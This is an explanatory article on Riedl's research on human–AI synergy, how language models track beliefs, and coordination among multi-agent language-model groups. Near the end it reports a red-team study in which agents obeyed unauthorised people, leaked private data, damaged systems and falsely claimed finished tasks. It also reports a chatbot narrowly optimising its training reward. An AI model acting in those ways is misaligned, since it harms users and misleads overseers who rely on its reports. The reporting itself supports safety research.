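The last row weights each subject by its number of questions. GPT-4o averaged 71 per cent when it answered with one letter, the same figure that Northeastern University gave. People with GPT-4o beat that score but stayed well below the 87 per cent that GPT-4o reached when it could write out its reasoning, as it does for ordinary users. The raw gain over people alone is closer to 20 points than to the 29 that Riedl and Weidmann report, though their figure adjusts for ability and difficulty.

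The case for synergy is stronger with Llama. Its full answers were right 88 per cent of the time in elementary maths and 62 per cent in physics, so the 39 per cent figure greatly understates its ability. Even so, people working with it did about as well as Llama alone in maths and slightly better in physics. Chang and colleagues found that people could often spot its mistakes.

Riedl and Rosas also argued for synergy because people with AI improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Copying its answers would not easily explain this, but how many questions count as unsolvable again depends on how the AI had to respond. Chang and colleagues examined questions that the models nearly always got wrong, even when they gave full answers, but that people working with them got right. In almost half of those conversations the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that the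 person's prompts had helped it. Synergy therefore seems to occur on some questions, but with GPT-4o the losses on others outweighed it.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In most of those experiments, participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Experiments with feedback showed somewhat more synergy, although they also differed in other ways.

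GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. People probably have less to add to these newer models on questions like these, since the meta-analysis found losses where the AI was the better partner. The estimates of 29 and 23 points are for the two 2024 models and should not be used as forecasts for newer ones.

### Theory of mind and advice for users

Riedl and Weidmann's most distinctive finding is that people with better theory of mind, the ability to take another's perspective, did better with AI but no better alone. The same person also got better responses from the AI when they did more perspective-taking. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others told the chatbot what they found difficult and asked for an explanation at their level.

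There is good evidence that prompts matter. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone always got it right. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations. It often failed in the rest because the person had left out something important. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to retype or summarise each question. A user who can paste in the full text needs less perspective-taking to write a good prompt. A poor prompt may also come from lack of effort.

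Riedl and Rosas went further and wrote that people with no theory of mind get no benefit from AI. Their estimate for such people is close to zero (−0.07), but its margin of error runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so AI could substantially help or harm them.

Riedl has turned the finding into advice for people who use AI at work. "There's no special AI skill," he told Northeastern University. "It's just good old-fashioned soft skills." On this view, employers who train staff only in writing prompts would leave out important skills. Riedl also expects AI to narrow the gap between workers, with the best workers still ahead. The study's results for weaker and stronger participants fit this, at least for short exam questions. The claim about soft skills goes beyond the data, because the study did not test whether the people who worked well with AI also worked well with other people.

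The partnership also depends on the AI's ability to adapt to the person. According to Riedl and Rosas, only the humans adapted in the 2025 data. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) studied AI that has information about its user. They argued that personalisation can help most over a long exchange, by complementing what the user knows and not only by improving the first answer. In their view, good collaboration requires each partner to have a workable model of the other's goals and knowledge. Riedl has since tested a similar idea on groups made up only of language models.

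## 2025–2026: studying language models themselves

Riedl's study with Weidmann had linked success with AI to the human user's theory of mind. From 2025 Riedl also studied the models themselves, asking how they keep track of what others believe and whether groups of them can work as a team. Much of this work connects him with David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern whose group specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers.

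### How a model tracks beliefs

Nikhil Prakash of Bau's group led *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). Riedl was the fourth of eight authors. The method builds on earlier work by Prakash, Bau and their co-author Atticus Geiger, not on Riedl's.

The researchers wrote short stories about two characters who each do one thing. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what Bob believes the cup contains. Only three of the 15 models tested got more than 80 per cent right both on these stories and on versions in which one character could watch the other. The main experiments used one of the three, Meta's Llama-3-70B.

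A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, that each layer updates in turn. A step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The model then copies the labels "second character" and "second object" to the token "coffee", which already has the label "second drink".

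To answer the question about Carla and the cup, the model brings another copy of the labels "second character" and "second object" to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches this pair with the same pair at "coffee" and fetches the label beside it, "second drink". The researchers call this the binding lookback. The last token now has the right label but not the word, so in the answer lookback the model uses the label to find the token "coffee" and fetch the word.

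A cloakroom works in a similar way, with one copy of a number going on the coat and the other to the guest. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they read the story before the question. Tagging each item and looking it up later is easier than preparing an answer to every possible question.

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so Bob should now know about the coffee. In these stories, the researchers found a visibility lookback, in which the model gives a separate label to the sentence about observing and later uses that label to fetch information about Carla when asked about Bob. This information is probably Carla's order label, but the researchers could not confirm this using stories with only two characters.

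To test their account, the researchers ran the model on two stories, copied some activations from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In one test, the answer to the first story was "coffee", the second drink. In the second story, Carla came first and poured tea, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the first run with those from the second. If these activations hold the word itself, the answer should become "tea". If they hold only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the first story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

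Both changes occurred, but at different depths. Swaps in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" result is the most persuasive evidence in the paper, because a model that only carried the word forward would never produce it.

Other tests, also with 80 cases each, supported the earlier steps. For the visibility step, swapping the sentence about observing worked up to layer 23, and swapping the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to swap both, as one would expect if the sentence and the question each hold one half of a matching pair.

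The evidence covers simple stories that the model had already answered correctly. The other two successful models, one larger and one smaller, showed the same pattern. Llama-3-70B also showed it in a preliminary test on more varied stories, although it stored the labels in different parts of its activations. None of the three models answered reliably when the stories had three characters, three objects and statements about who could see whom.

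The prompt also spelled out the rules, including that characters have beliefs only about what they have done or seen. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a model applies those rules than of whether it would infer beliefs without such instructions. A model could use much of the same bookkeeping to answer questions that don't involve minds, such as which key is in which drawer. Prakash and colleagues cautioned that their findings are not evidence of conscious reasoning. They hope that knowledge of these internal signals will help researchers detect deception, which may be impossible to recognise from a model's answers alone.

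### When is a group of models a team?

Riedl alone wrote *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who both co-wrote the lookback paper, commented on it. Developers often say that multi-agent systems are more than the sum of their parts, and Riedl wanted a way to test that claim.

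His agents played a guessing game that the psychologist Robert Goldstone and colleagues designed for people. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing.

Suppose two agents' guesses must add up to 30. If both guess 20, the total is too high, and if both then drop to 10, it is too low. If only one had dropped to 10, they would have hit the target. Identical agents can still reach 30 if both settle on 15, but this fails with a target of 31. They end up switching together between 15 and 16, for totals of 30 and 32, until one moves and the other stays. Ten identical agents can win only if the target is divisible by ten.

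Riedl looked for informational synergy, which is information about an outcome that several agents' actions provide together but none provides alone. For example, suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but you can work it out if you know both.

The mathematics uses mutual information, I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each light switch alone gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1, so the synergy is 1 bit. For a group of n agents, Riedl's criterion is

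S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

Here V is the group's error in one round (its total minus the target), V′ is its error in the next round, and X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' guesses, each minus an equal share of the target. A positive S means the group's error gives more information about the next error than the individual guesses give in total, counting each guess separately. If the group's error gives 0.5 bits and each of ten guesses gives 0.03 bits, S is 0.2 bits.

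The criterion can miss real synergy. If ten agents all give the same 0.06 bits, the formula subtracts that information ten times and S falls to −0.1. Riedl therefore added a measure for pairs of agents, which divides their joint information into four parts:

information from a pair = unique to the first + unique to the second + shared by both + synergy

Short runs of data can make these quantities look larger than they are, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data.

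### What the prompts changed

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

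Both measures indicated synergy when the results were pooled over all the groups, but the evidence from the group-level criterion is weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups met it at the 5 per cent significance level, fewer than expected by chance, so this evidence comes only from the pooled tests. When Riedl repeated the experiment with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same share passed (3.3 per cent), but one of the pooled tests showed no sign of synergy. The measure for pairs provides stronger evidence, since about 32 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups passed it.

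The instruction to think about others changed how the groups behaved. The guesses of three agents, taken together, carried clear information about the group's next error only when the agents received this prompt. The agents also differed more consistently from one another, for example in how high they tended to guess. Riedl concluded that the prompt had turned separate individuals into a collective with a shared goal and complementary roles.

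The prompt told agents to consider others' roles and to "complement the group", so some of the difference may come from agents following that instruction rather than coordinating on their own. The third agent's guess also added almost no information beyond the best pair's guesses, so the coordination was fairly simple.

Nor did the groups win significantly more often. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt, and found these success rates, in per cent:

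| Model | Game only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Among the three stronger models, differences of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but thinking about others brought no clear further gain with any model. In the GPT-4.1 groups, the particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

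Riedl also examined whether synergy helps groups succeed. Neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). He compared this with human teams, which need a common aim as well as different contributions. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, suggested that the third prompt helped slightly by increasing synergy in the first ten rounds. The estimated effect was 0.034 on a scale from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

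This result is hard to reconcile with the measure for pairs, which detected synergy in only 18 per cent of groups with the third prompt, compared with 44 per cent with personas alone and 37 per cent with the plain prompt. The two analyses cover different parts of the game, and Riedl acknowledged that it is difficult to connect synergy with performance. For example, groups that fail play for longer, which gives them more time to develop patterns.

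The framework has also been tested on only one task, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary guesses, so results may differ on other tasks. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026), with Riedl as third of four authors, reports simulations in which agents that could interpret many others did better on coordination tasks but worse on negotiation. Those agents were simple search programs, not language models.

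Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, could get stuck rereading the instructions in an endless loop. This happened when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, and an agent didn't account for the other players having changed their guesses. Riedl called this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and reduced it by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

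Riedl named no outside grant for this research, though he did for much of his earlier work on teams. Computing support came from DASH, a D'Amore-McKim School of Business initiative that provides AI resources for research and teaching. According to the school, DASH built a shared desktop computer for projects that need only a fraction of the university's main cluster. The school's *DASH_Box* lists a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Riedl has used the machine for research on AI, the workforce and networks.

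### People and models at the same game

Riedl's experiment had no human groups, but Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj at Indiana University have since matched groups of language models with 18 groups of 2 to 17 people from an earlier study (*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, 2026). Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. Players learned the exact size of the error in half of the games and only its direction in the other half.

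People made much better use of the exact error than the models did. In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups using a single model needed 5.0 to 11.3. When players in these small groups learned only the direction, as in Riedl's version, the models were slightly faster than people (6.7 to 9.0 rounds against 9.3). In groups of ten or more, people took 12.9 rounds and the models 12.4 to 14.6, with unsolved games counted as 15. The models' weakness at coordination is therefore less general than the paper's title suggests.

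The difference in behaviour is clearer. When the total was off by 10, people typically corrected it by about 8 and models by about 14, so the models tended to overshoot. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model agent ever did this. People also improved from game to game, while most models improved little or not at all.

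These results weaken Riedl's parallel with human groups. His agents could differ consistently in how high they guessed while all of them kept changing their guesses, so their "roles" may have been less useful than those of people who kept their guesses the same. Maini and colleagues also told agents in small groups to adopt consistent roles, but this brought no systematic improvement.

Training had more effect than prompting. The Indiana researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason. Groups often did best after a moderate amount of this training, when agents sometimes changed their guesses and sometimes kept them. All the models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may coordinate better.

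### Unforeseen behaviour in use

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents with access to email and files in a live laboratory environment. Riedl was one of 38 authors, and Bau was the last author. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems or wasted computing resources. Unsafe practices spread between agents, and some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The researchers also recorded attempts that the agents resisted. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

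Riedl commented on a more harmless surprise in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026). After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175 per cent. Riedl explained that training rewards a model for answers people like, and that the model may optimize for that reward much more narrowly than its developers intended. "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else," he said, adding that the next habit could be far more harmful. He attributed the problem to pressure on companies to release new models with limited time for testing.

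OpenAI's investigation broadly supports Riedl's explanation, though it found a more specific cause. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and further training spread such metaphors to other personalities.

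Riedl also expected such habits to persist, and this one did for a while. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, but goblins became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI also found the creatures in that model's training data. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, so developers can correct a habit like this once they trace it.
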